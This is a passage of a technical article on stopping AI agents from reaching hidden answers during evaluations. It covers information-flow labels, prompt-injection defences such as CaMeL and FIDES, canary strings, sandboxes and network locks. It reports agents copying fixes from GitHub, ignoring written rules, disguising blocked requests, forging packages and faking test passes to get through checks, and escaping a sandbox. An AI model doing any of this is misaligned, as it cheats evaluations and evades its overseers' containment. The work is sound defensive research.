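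METR warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with its current set of tasks. Even the lowest figure could be too high, because METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to detect cheating, and any cheating run they miss counts as a success.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR has since published capability measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

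### Choosing what the agent gets back

The simplest protection is to allow fewer submissions. The total information revealed is at most the number of replies times the maximum each can hold, so ten exact scores on the 100-label test reveal at most 67 of the 100 bits, and ten pass-or-fail replies reveal at most 10. EdgeBench now limits submissions and imposes waiting times between them. A waiting time alone is a weak limit in long runs, since an agent that can submit every ten minutes can still make 72 submissions in 12 hours.

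Coarser scores also help, if they are coarse enough. When Blum and Hardt studied Kaggle, it rounded scores to five decimal places, which did not stop the majority-vote attack. With 4,000 labels, that attack still works when the scores are off by as much as 0.016. Removing the separate result for each case usually matters more. Those results let the EdgeBench agent solve for its targets, and Zhu and colleagues responded by combining or reducing such feedback. They also had the host computer score the agent's work at regular intervals and hide the results from the agent, so researchers can follow its progress without giving it extra feedback.

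If a program generates the labels, the evaluator should draw the seed from an unpredictable source and store it where the agent can't access it. Shuffling the variables would have been enough for the causal-discovery task. EdgeBench now tests programs with random behaviour, such as the walking robot, on several hidden seeds. Timing tests also need fresh inputs. In another of Shao and colleagues' constructed cases, the harness used the same inputs for the warm-up run and the timed run. The program stored its results during the warm-up, so the measured 0.009 milliseconds was the time it took to look them up.

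The last option is to score the finished work on a final test set that has never been used to give feedback. Kaggle does this with its private leaderboard. In the competition that Blum and Hardt rescored, 3,600 of the 12,000 test examples determined the public scores and the other 8,400 determined the final ranking. In their simulated attack, the combined random answers scored well on the 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard but did no better than chance on the other 8,000. A table of reconstructed answers would fail in the same way, and a lucky best-of-311 score would probably fall back towards the average.

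A final set doesn't expose a shortcut that also works on the final tasks. For example, if the generator lists causes before effects in those tasks too, a program that relies on this order will still score well. Once a developer uses the final score to improve the next version of an agent, the score has become feedback, and the next evaluation needs new labels.

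## Tracking information from hidden answers to the agent

Evaluators can block a route to the hidden answers by deleting a version history or limiting a grader's replies, but only if they know the route exists. Information-flow control, an older method from computer security, starts from the protected data instead. It gives the data a security label that records who may read them, passes that label on to everything computed from the data, and checks it before anything reaches a forbidden place. An evaluator could put such a label on every hidden test and reference solution.

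### Security labels and how they combine

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed ordering security labels and letting information move only upwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording how agents reach their results, counts her model among the field's foundations. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents.

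The simplest order has two labels, L for public and H for secret. L ⊑ H means that information may flow from L to H. When a computation combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at least as high as both. So L ⊔ H = H, and a public document becomes secret when someone pastes a secret line into it.

A label can also be a list of permitted readers. The join is then the overlap of the two lists, because only someone who may read both sources may read what comes out of them. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text made from both. For the Django task, two lists are enough. The bug report and the old project files get {agent, grader}, and the hidden tests and the gold patch get {grader}. Anything computed from both kinds of file gets

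{agent, grader} ∩ {grader} = {grader},

so the agent may not read it. Data that the agent may not read are "marked" for short.

Dynamic taint tracking does this bookkeeping while a program runs. When an agent calls a tool f, Costa and colleagues compute the label ℓ of the result as

ℓ(result) = ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) ⊔ ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₘ).

Here ℓ(f) is the label of the decision to call the tool, the a's are the arguments, and the x's are all the data the tool may read. Anything the tool may write gets the same label. Before data go to a destination, a policy checks that everyone with read access there is on the data's list of allowed readers.

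Information can also leak without being copied. If a script prints a line from a hidden test, that is an explicit flow. If it prints "yes" when the test expects an error and "no" otherwise, that is an implicit flow, because the output reveals something about the test without copying any of its text. The rule above catches this script because it marks the whole output of any tool that may have read the test. The rule does not cover what an observer can infer from which tools ran and in what order.

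Costa and colleagues therefore settle for explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. For any given sequence of steps, changing the secret data must not change the public data those steps produce, but the choice of sequence may depend on the secret. They argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because once the agent had run a tool that may read secrets, it could use almost no tool that writes to a public place.

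### CaMeL, FIDES and NeuroTaint

Researchers have built such systems for agents mainly to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives the rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do at a user's request can also happen through a model's mistake or an injected instruction. A check that depends on the model detecting the attack is therefore unreliable.

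CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from reading. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program in restricted Python. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an address. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. Separating the two models keeps an email from changing the plan, but the email could still supply a false address to a correctly chosen "send" tool, which the tag check is meant to catch.

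*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even restricted Python keeps features that prevent strong guarantees about information flow. One such feature is exceptions, which are errors that make a program jump to another part of its code. Secret data can affect whether the jump happens, which creates an implicit flow.

A plan written in advance also works poorly for bug repair, because an engineer seldom knows which file to open next before seeing the last result. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, lets the model choose each step after seeing the previous result. When a tool returns data that would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a separate model answer a question about the contents, such as whether an email asks for a meeting,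 with the reply restricted to "yes" or "no". A policy may let such a reply through, since one bit can hardly carry a malicious instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, without the yes-or-no replies, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attack attempts succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded outcomes that the benchmark misjudged. This result is a little less impressive than it looks, because they had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, and nobody has that list in real use.

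The checks also stopped a lot of honest work. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across the four environments, FIDES completed an average of about 50% of the tasks, compared with 42% for the basic agent with checks and 84% for the basic agent without them. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

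*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which audits finished runs to find out which untrusted source influenced which sensitive action. It does not block anything. It builds a graph of the run, including anything the agent stored in one session and retrieved in another, then compares the text of each source with the text of the action. If nothing matches, a language model judges whether the agent would still have acted the same way if the source had been replaced by something neutral.

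Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios, half of which involve a flow from a source to an action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, used as a detector, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, which is about as good as random guessing. The comparison seems unfair to FIDES, which its designers built to block risky paths, not to determine whether content actually travelled along them. FIDES also raised no alarms on four of the twenty agent frameworks. This accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may have more to do with how it was connected to them than with its detection method. The systems did about equally well on two older benchmarks.

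Another weakness of TaintBench is that it counts a scenario as positive if its design calls for a flow, even if none occurred in the run. NeuroTaint's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent. Cai and colleagues think that the stronger model often refused to carry out the attack, so fewer flows occurred. That is likely, but the figures don't show how many flows NeuroTaint missed and how many never happened.

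### The answer key as the protected source

An email assistant has to read private mail to be useful, so FIDES checks labels just before a tool call and treats sending text to the model as harmless. In an evaluation, sending the answer to the model is the harm. The check therefore has to come earlier. If h is the conversation so far, including the newest tool result, the harness may send h to the model only if

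agent ∈ ℓ(h).

FIDES's design allows for this, since a policy can examine every step and not only tool calls. But some of its other features become dangerous. A variable that the model can pass on without reading helps protect an email assistant from malicious text, but an agent fixing a bug could use one to move the repaired file into the project without reading it. The patch would then contain the whole answer even though nothing forbidden had entered the agent's context. An ordinary file-copy command has the same effect. The submitted patch therefore needs its own check under the same rule, that every part of it must come from data the agent was allowed to read.

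A yes-or-no reply carries only one bit, which is too little for an injected instruction but can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no test question. An evaluator who allows these replies therefore has to count them, just like replies from a grader.

An evaluation should also treat unlabelled files as off limits until someone has decided that the task needs them. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which introduces a version of FIDES for programmers, warns that unlabelled tools count as trusted and public by default. Microsoft is considering a stricter default. The current one would leave hidden answers exposed in an evaluation, because nobody had noticed most of the copies that agents found in build folders and package caches, so nobody would have labelled them.

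### The Django run with labels attached

Suppose the Django image contains a forgotten build folder with a copy of the repaired code, like the one in the Ansible task, and that the strict default gives it the label {grader}. The run then goes like this:

1. The harness sends the bug report to the model. The context has the label {agent, grader}.
2. The agent opens the old file that contains `authenticate()`. The tool has read only permitted data, so the label of the context stays the same.
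3. The agent searches the whole disk for "authenticate". The search opens the old project and the build folder, and its result gets {agent, grader} ∩ {grader} = {grader}.
4. If the harness lets the result through, the context also gets {grader}.
5. The model writes an edit. The edit depends on the context, so the changed file gets {grader}, and so does the patch that contains it.

The leak becomes visible at the third step, before the model has seen anything. If the search tool labels each matching line separately, as FIDES can label separate fields of an email, the harness can drop only the lines that came from the build folder and keep the rest of the search result.

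The third step can be hard to carry out because the rule depends on what the tool may have read. This is easy to determine for a tool that opens one named file. For a shell command, the only safe assumption in advance is that it may read the entire disk. A single marked file would then cause every shell command's result to be marked, including the output of a command that prints the date. To avoid this, the harness would have to record which files were actually opened by each command and by any program it started.

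#### Blocking the result, stopping the run or voiding the score

A hypothetical benchmark shows how much the response matters. It has 100 tasks, 20 of which contain a forgotten copy of the fix that the agent comes across every time. Without the copies, the agent would solve 10 of those 20 tasks and 48 of the other 80, so its true score is 58%.

| Response to the marked result | Solved | Reported score |
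|---|---|---|
| Let it through and count the run | 68 of 100 | 68% |
| Block the result and let the agent continue | 58 of 100 | 58% |
| Stop the run or void its score, and count a failure | 48 of 100 | 48% |
| Stop the run or void its score, and drop the task | 48 of 80 | 60% |

Blocking gives the right score here only if the refusal doesn't help the agent. FIDES reports a blocked call to the model so that the model can try something else, which is sensible for an office assistant. In an evaluation, a message that access to the build folder is forbidden would show the agent where to look for an answer, and the agent might then search for another copy. It is better to return what the search would have found if the folder didn't exist.

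Stopping the run saves money, because if the agent comes across the copy at step 12 of 50, the evaluator doesn't pay for the other 38 steps. However, the agent may have been close to its own solution, and this rule will stop agents that explore widely more often than agents that don't. The 60% in the last row is nearly right only because the exposed tasks were not much harder than the rest. If they had been the hardest in the set, dropping them would have inflated the score considerably.

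Voiding the score uses up a full run and yields no measurement either, but it leaves a record of what the agent did with the answer. It is also the only option when someone discovers the leak after the run, as has usually happened so far. Blocking therefore seems best when the labels are reliable, and rerunning the evaluation in a repaired environment seems best when they are not.

### After the model has read a marked result

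If a marked result reaches the model, tracking becomes very coarse. An analyst can follow a value from one variable to the next in an ordinary program, but nobody can do this reliably inside a language model, so Costa and colleagues give each output the combined label of everything in the model's input. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. After the agent has read one untrusted report, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless someone removes the report from the context.

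In the Django run, marking one line at step 12 also marks every later message, every file the agent edits and every test result that depends on those files. The patch gets the same label whether the agent ignored the line or copied it, so the label means only that the patch may depend on the answer. This is acceptable for deciding which runs to repeat, but it is little help in estimating how much the leak raised the score.

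An evaluator can still recover something from a run after a leak. Costa and colleagues mention a method by other researchers that finds the messages that influenced a reply and generates the reply again from those alone. The harness could similarly go back to step 12, remove the marked line and continue from there, which amounts to blocking the line late. An evaluator who saves the project after each edit can also grade the last version from before the leak. The marked line didn't influence that version, but its score will usually be too low because the agent hadn't finished.

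#### Answers that never had a label

These methods don't work for an answer on the open web. Labels pass from marked data to the copies and results that a system makes from it, but the evaluator's gold patch is itself a copy of Django's public page, so labeling the patch doesn't label the page.

The harness could label a web page as containing a hidden answer when the page arrives. Labelling every page would mark the run as contaminated after the first search, while labelling none would let the agent use the upstream fix undetected. To label only the right pages, the harness has to recognise the answer by its address, date or text, which amounts to a blocklist or date filter and has the same faults. Answers that a model memorised in training also have no label.

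### Matching the text

Comparing the agent's output with the hidden answer to look for shared text takes less work than full tracking. NeuroTaint does this in several ways. One method finds the longest series of elements that appear in both texts in the same order, not necessarily next to each other, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. Cai and colleagues raise an alarm at 0.15, a threshold they set low because the texts they compare are often short. Another method turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are. A third does the same with small pieces of a long document, since one relevant paragraph hardly affects the list for a whole web page.

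On TaintBench, NeuroTaint found all 45 flows where matching wording remained, and 75 of the 85 where the agent had rewritten the content and only its meaning remained. The ten misses in the second group, out of 13 overall, came mainly from scenarios where the content was paraphrased several times or passed through stored memory.

Code is probably harder to track than the emails and reports in TaintBench. A programmer can write Django's two-line fix in many ways, such as using one condition or two, or reversing the test and indenting the rest of the function. A copied fix may therefore share few words with the gold patch. But the fix is so short that two engineers could easily write the same lines independently. At a threshold of 0.15, almost any two pieces of Django code would match. Most of NeuroTaint's false alarms similarly involved output that was on the same topic as the source or that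 the model could have produced from general knowledge.

### Canary strings and planted answers

A canary string is random text that occurs nowhere else, so finding it shows contact with the source rather than coincidence. NeuroTaint adds one to the content a tool returns and looks for it in the agent's later actions. It found all 15 TaintBench flows of this type, and Cai and colleagues report no false alarms from it. They also say the string survives most summaries because it is at the end of the text. This explanation is hard to follow, since a summary that cuts off the end would remove the string first.

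In an evaluation, canary strings naturally belong in the answer files. The harness can then search each tool result for the strings before passing it to the model. With 128 random bits, an accidental match is practically impossible, and using a different string in each copy of the answers would show which copy the agent had reached. Searching only the final patch would miss most copying, because an agent that takes two lines of code has no reason to take a random comment too.

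The method has limits. A command that prints only part of a file may leave the string out, and a compressed or compiled copy may not contain it in readable form. The evaluator can't add a string to someone else's web page. Anyone who copies a file can delete the string, as some people who reposted HLE did.

Paraphrase is less of a problem for a planted false answer. The evaluator puts a wrong answer where an agent could find it but should not look, and checks whether the agent submits it. If the planted answer is a wrong year, for example, the year stays the same when the agent rewrites the sentence around it. This is close to a practical test of noninterference, because the evaluator swaps one hidden label for another and checks whether the agent's output changes.

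How much a match proves depends on how likely it is to happen by chance. Suppose each question has four options, one of the three wrong options is the planted one, and an honest agent's mistakes are spread evenly across all three. If that agent gets 40 questions wrong, it will match about 13 planted answers by chance. If the answers are six-digit numbers instead, even one match is strong evidence that the agent saw the planted answer.

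Planted false answers catch only agents that copy without checking. An ordinary search, like the one Claude Opus 4.6 made before submitting its answer in one of the BrowseComp runs, would expose a false answer. In a bug-repair task, the agent can run the visible tests on a false patch and see it fail. An evaluator could instead plant a working repair that contains an arbitrary detail, such as an odd variable name or an unusual error message. Checking the repair would not reveal that it was planted, but an agent that rewrote the code would remove the detail.

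A false answer can also harm honest runs. An agent may open a leftover file during normal exploration, believe what it finds and spoil a repair that it would otherwise have got right. The score would then understate the agent's skill. Planted answers are therefore better suited to a separate diagnostic run than to the scored run. Publishing them on the open web would be worse, because people would read them too.

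### The cost of false alarms

In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to build another agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices, and the harness tests the result on hidden cases. Before any scored run, the researchers used a program to search the agent's files, its exchanges with the model and the event log for signs of a leak. They deliberately tuned the program to raise too many alarms, and a person read each flagged passage in context.

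Across seven tasks, the program raised 348 alarms, and none was a real leak. For example, it flagged the phrase "ground truth", which agents used for test cases they had invented themselves. Reading all the alarms would take 29 hours, assuming five minutes each. If each alarm independently had a 1% chance of being real, there would be only about a 3% chance of finding no real leaks among 348, so the share of real alarms is probably below 1% in a benchmark like this one.

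A low hit rate is partly a sign that the benchmark is well built. Srivastava and colleagues start the environment with the hidden cases only after they have shut down the agent's container, so there was little to find. But the 348 false alarms don't rule out a leak. A search for certain words can't find an answer that reached the agent in other words, and reviewers may not read an alarm very carefully after dismissing 300 in a row.

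Better detectors can also raise mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. On TaintBench, NeuroTaint caught 93.5% of the flows and wrongly flagged 8% of the scenarios without one. At those rates, if 2% of an evaluation's 1,000 runs had a leak, NeuroTaint would raise about 19 correct alarms and 78 false ones. If 16% had a leak, the rate of retrieval in the AuraForge audit, it would raise about 150 correct alarms and 67 false ones. Half of TaintBench's scenarios contain a flow, so any detector looks more precise there than it would in an evaluation with few leaks.

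A second check can filter out false alarms. When Cai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review NeuroTaint's 203 alarms, it dismissed all 16 false ones, but also 8 of the 187 correct ones. This review works well if the evaluator's main constraint is human reading time, but is less suitable if a single missed leak could change a ranking.

### Isolation checks in current evaluations

AppSci-Bench stores the answers separately and searches the records afterwards, but it doesn't track security labels through the run. Two other recent evaluations also rely on separation and partial checks.

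Song, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, tested agents that operate apps and websites. They examined what the models could see, including the feedback after each action and the results from tools, and found no answers or grader data there. They say the checks cover only the interfaces and records they inspected and are "not a formal information-flow proof". An unexamined path could still exist, as with any audit of this kind, because an audit covers only the paths that someone thought of.

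*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) comes closer to a flow policy, though for a model in training rather than an agent with a shell. The model learns to predict what small programs print, and a separate program, the examiner, keeps the exam questions. The training side gives the examiner each new model with a list of all the programs it trained on. The examiner removes any exam question that matches a program on the list, runs the exam, and returns only totals, without the questions or individual grades.

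The filter removes exact matches and those that differ only in comments and spacing. In the final series, it removed one of the 889 questions for one of the four training lines. A program built from the same template as an exam question but with different numbers passes the filter, although practising on it might help with that question.

The totals also carry information. Schröder acknowledges that results from earlier series on the same exam had influenced the design of later ones, so the examiner drew a new exam of 2,340 questions for a further test. The original exam file is public. It stays separate from the training side only as long as the training code never opens it, and no label would stop the code from doing so.

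## Limiting what the agent can reach

An agent can't read an answer that is neither in its sandbox nor reachable over an open connection. If evaluators remove access, they don't have to trace information through a model, but someone still has to find the copies of the answer and the connections to them before the run starts.

The idea of limiting what an agent can reach comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued for what they called least privilege, which means that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. A system can grant these privileges through capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each let the holder use one particular resource. A program that holds only a ticket to read one file can read that file and nothing else.

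Most sandboxes don't use tickets. A shell command can normally use anything the agent's account can, which may be most of the disk and the whole internet. Capability scoping gets a similar result by limiting the account's access to what the task needs. For the Django bug, the agent gets the old project files, the packages the project depends on, permission to edit the code and run the visible tests, and a connection to the model. It can't access later commits, GitHub or the grader's files.

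Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to list what a program may use rather than what it may not. If a needed package is missing from the list of what is allowed, the task breaks and people notice, whereas a mirror site missing from a list of what is forbidden can leak answers for months unnoticed.

### Written rules and enforced limits

Telling the agent what not to use takes less work than limiting its access, but some agents ignored such instructions in both the AuraForge audit and the study by Ludwig and colleagues.

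*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compares a written rule with an enforced one. Dhuri built small software projects in which a coding agent could take a forbidden shortcut. In some, a service rejected the agent's request, and the documentation mentioned an old address that would have worked but was marked "do not use". Some runs included a rules file of about 300 words that prohibited the shortcut. To enforce the rule, Dhuri placed a gate, a simple filter, between the agent and the service. It blocked every request on a fixed list and logged the attempt.

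Agents tried a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, and the gate stopped all five. Three of those runs lacked the rules file and two had it. Another 45 runs had no gate and only a neutral file without such rules. In 7 of them, the same kinds of request reached the service, which refused them in 3.

These results are weak evidence about the rules file. Three against two is not a meaningful difference, and a mistake in the run script turned the gate on in every run with the rules file at these boundaries, so Dhuri never tested the file alone there. One agent may have responded to the file. In all five of its runs without the file, it used an access token it had found, but with the file it tried only once, and the gate blocked it. The gate's perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because Dhuri knew every forbidden request in advance, and evaluators who have to hide an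 answer usually don't.

The rules file also led the coding agent Codex CLI to apply one of its general rules to parts of the tasks that didn't call for it, and the agent's score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

Dhuri's own set-up also broke the principle of least privilege. It left the access keys of four AI companies in every agent's environment, though no agent needed another company's key. One agent printed all four keys, but none used another company's key.

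Enforced limits can have gaps too. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) considers an agent that may build a research program but may not read some of the program's source files. It lists fifteen ways the contents of those files could still reach the agent, and an instruction file blocks none of them. Some involve programs the agent is allowed to run, such as the compiler, which has to read the files, and version control, which keeps copies of them. Others involve the scaffold's own file tools, which may follow different permission rules from the shell, so a file blocked in one may be readable through the other. The list is mostly analysis, because the paper's experiment covered only two of the fifteen.

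### Rebuilding the version history

Evaluators can first limit the agent's access when they build the image. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had an unusual amount to hide at this stage. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 consecutive programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent implements each request on top of its own earlier work, and the commits after the starting point contain the developers' solutions to all 20.

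Deleting the branches and tags that lead to those commits leaves the commits themselves in Git's database. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), which tests a search index for coding agents, therefore also runs a clean-up that discards unreferenced commits immediately. A program then looks for any later commit that survived and cancels the run if it finds one. It cancelled 12 runs, so the clean-up evidently doesn't always work.

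Cuadron and Gupta rebuild the history instead of cleaning it. They create an empty database and copy into it only the commits that lead up to the starting point, with a single branch and none of the logs that Git keeps of earlier positions. This avoids having to find and remove everything forbidden.

Rebuilding the repository keeps the agent from reading later commits, but it can still read earlier ones. *Code Isn't Memory* audited 386 runs and found five in which the agent had opened an old commit that changed the same files as the reference fix. The audit counts these as leaks, although removing the commits would change the task. Counting them seems too strict for an ordinary bug repair, but it would be right when the task is to fix a regression or rewrite a removed feature.

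*VulnBump* (2026) asks agents to replace insecure packages in real projects and copies only the starting commit of each one. This removes every earlier solution, along with the notes an engineer might have consulted.

### Removing stray copies and checking the image

The repaired code may also be elsewhere on the disk, so Cuadron and Gupta remove build products, caches, saved credentials and leftover copies of the project from a later date. They also correct the records of installed packages, which had listed the project's future version. They have to keep the files that the tests need, so they list these in a record that the agent cannot change.

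They then check each sealed image in four ways:

1. A script starts a fresh container and confirms, among other things, that the files match the starting commit exactly, that the database holds no unreferenced commits and that no credentials remain.
2. The AI agents that did the sealing work through a checklist of things a script could miss, such as whether the project's original last commit is really gone and whether the size of the image is plausible.
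3. A program applies the developers' 20 solutions in order and runs the hidden tests after each one. This shows that the removals haven't broken the task.
4. The grader rebuilds the history from the starting point when it grades a run and flags any commit that doesn't belong. Cuadron and Gupta also attacked it themselves, including by trying to recover the solutions from the history.

Of Cuadron and Gupta's 397 original environments, 172 failed the first test with the developers' solutions. They had GPT-5.6 Sol repair the build instructions, and 167 of the 172 then passed. A later audit found that some of the passes were faked. For example, some repairs altered the outcomes that the test program recorded, and some put the names of hidden tests into the image, where an agent might have found them. The acceptance check had been running inside the image it was checking. Cuadron and Gupta discarded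 all 32 environments that the audit flagged and moved the check outside the image.

Even after copies of the code are removed, the accompanying documents can reveal too much. Dan and colleagues classified 22 SWE-Bench Pro tasks as having instructions that gave away details of the solution or the tests. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents build prediction models for 36 published scientific problems. They kept the test labels outside the container, but for most tasks the documentation inside stated the score that the published method had reached. Such scores don't reveal the answers, but an agent can use them to decide whether to stop or keep working. In two of the longer runs, the agent used them to estimate how well it was doing on the test.

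A task's name can also lead an agent to the answer, as the OpenLibrary task's identifier did. For this reason, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which tests agents on the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, gives each game a random alias. An agent may still recognise a public game once it starts playing.

### Separate user accounts

Some protected files have to stay on the machine because the task needs them while the agent works. For example, a game has to run for the agent to play it, but reading the game's program would reveal the rules the agent is supposed to discover. The usual solution is to run the game and the agent under different user accounts and have the operating system block the agent's account from reading the game's files.

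*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) runs the agent's code under a restricted account as a second line of defence for the same ARC-AGI-3 games. Its harness inspects the code before running it, but the inspection has a known gap. An agent that got through the gap and reached a shell still couldn't open the game's source from the restricted account. The developers scanned the running games every 30 minutes, 18 times in all, and found no leak. They found log files that every account on the machine could read, but no agent had referred to them.

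Separate accounts protect only the files whose permissions are set correctly. *VulnBump* reduces the risk from wrong permissions by making the whole disk read-only except for the project and a scratch folder. This limits what an agent can change, but not what it can read.

Some programs also can't run without exposing part of what should stay hidden. A web app, for example, sends part of its code to the browser that displays it. In Alibaba's *RecreationWorld* (2026), agents rebuild an app that they can use but aren't supposed to copy, and the benchmark withholds the original code only "where the platform permits".

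Accounts on one machine also share an operating system, so a flaw in it can expose everything at once. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) therefore keeps expected answers out of any container that runs the agent's code.

### Opening and closing the network

Dan and colleagues blocked network access on SWE-Bench Pro after a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks again. The difference of 114 tasks, or 32%, probably overstates the effect of copying somewhat, because the model had solved all 351 the first time and chance could only lower that number on the second attempt.

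But chance is unlikely to explain most of the drop. Dan and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. If blocking leaks had no effect, the two numbers should have been similar. Jain's comparisons with a strict harness at Cursor also showed large gaps for some models.

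Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on the 642 tasks of the revised benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, with the network open. In 32 of the 642 runs, the agent contacted code-hosting sites, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project the task came from. That is far less than the earlier copying, but they don't name the model behind the earlier figure, so we can't conclude that agents have become more honest.

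Their locked protocol sets network access separately for each phase of a run:

| Phase | Network access | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the sandbox | Open | The agent hasn't started |
| Agent at work | Only the address of the model | The agent can't download the fix |
| Running the tests | Open | 32 tasks download packages during testing |

The lock blocked all contact with code hosts. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model, and the harness blocked that too.

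The table also shows that the network reopens for the tests. The agent has stopped by then, but the code it wrote runs during the tests and could in principle still fetch something. Nothing in the results suggests that an agent has done this. An evaluator can rule it out by supplying every package in advance and testing offline. Cuadron and Gupta collected about 3,000 package files so that their sealed images would work without a network.

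#### Tools that run somewhere else

Blocking the sandbox's network access doesn't stop web searches that run outside the sandbox, so the locked protocol also disables the web tools in Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that ran most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models.

Evaluators can easily miss one of these tools. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* describes an evaluation with a container, a proxy that allowed connections only to the model service, and web search turned off. A search tool still worked through the scaffold's connected apps. Excluding every block of runs in which an agent had tried to use it protected the result but wasted those runs.

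Houlamy and colleagues put a relay between the agent and the model's provider. By default, it forwards only requests for the model's replies, which blocks the provider's web search, code execution and file storage. The relay also adds the access key itself, so the agent never has one.

#### Permitted services

Information can pass through every service that stays open. Houlamy and colleagues point out that a filter on web addresses checks where a connection goes but not what it carries, so allowing an address allows everything the service offers. If an evaluator permits a code-hosting site for its documentation, the agent can also read the fixes there. If a service stores files, an agent can leave something for an agent in a later run to find. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism shared by several users is a potential path for information between them.

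Sometimes the task needs the risky service. An agent in *VulnBump* has to install newer packages, so the benchmark leaves the package registries open and blocks GitHub and several of its mirrors. The registries could also carry later releases of the project that the agent is repairing, if its developers publish it there. For two projects that download files from GitHub during set-up, the benchmark lifts the general block and relies on rules in the agent's web-fetching tool, which don't apply to the shell.

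Evaluators can limit what a permitted service offers. For many bug-repair tasks, a read-only collection of the package versions that existed on the day of the bug report would be enough. The agent could then install what the project needs without finding a release that contains the fix, and a fresh collection for each run would keep runs from passing anything to each other. Someone would have to build and maintain these collections, which is probably why many evaluations use the public registries instead.

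All of these limits work only if the agent can't escape the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to their tasks. Houlamy and colleagues assume that containers and virtual machines enforce their configured boundaries, and take responsibility only for configuring those boundaries correctly. That assumption seems fair for ordinary programming tasks, but it is much weaker for tests where a strong model must break into software.

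### Grading the patch in a fresh container

After the agent stops, the grader has to run the agent's code, and SWE-Bench Pro's original harness did so in the same sandbox the agent had used. Dan and colleagues showed the danger with a scripted agent that repaired nothing but got full marks by replacing the program that runs the tests with one that reported success.

The locked protocol saves the agent's changes to the project as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the image and runs the grader there. Changes elsewhere on the disk don't carry over. If the result differs from the one in the agent's sandbox, the harness grades the patch twice more in clean containers and takes the majority of the three clean results.

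Once the network was closed, some agents that couldn't download a package made a fake one outside the project. Gemini did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and another model, Inkling, also forged a package version. All of these solutions passed in the agent's sandbox and failed in the clean container. Forging a package is grader gaming, since the agent learns nothing about the answer, but an evaluator who closes one channel should expect some agents to try something else.

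Fresh containers can also help honest agents. Dan and colleagues compared scaffolds and graded each run in the same sandbox the agent had used. In 13 runs, the grader crashed because the agent had rebuilt a component with a different version of a program than the grader used, and these runs counted as failures. Grading in a clean copy of the sandbox would probably have prevented most of these crashes.

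The patch is the one remaining channel. If the agent puts an imitation of a missing library in its patch, the imitation is copied into the fresh container too. Dan and colleagues look for such imitations in a separate audit. The expected results are also in the container where the agent's code runs, unless the harness keeps them elsewhere.

#### Keeping the expected answers out of the container

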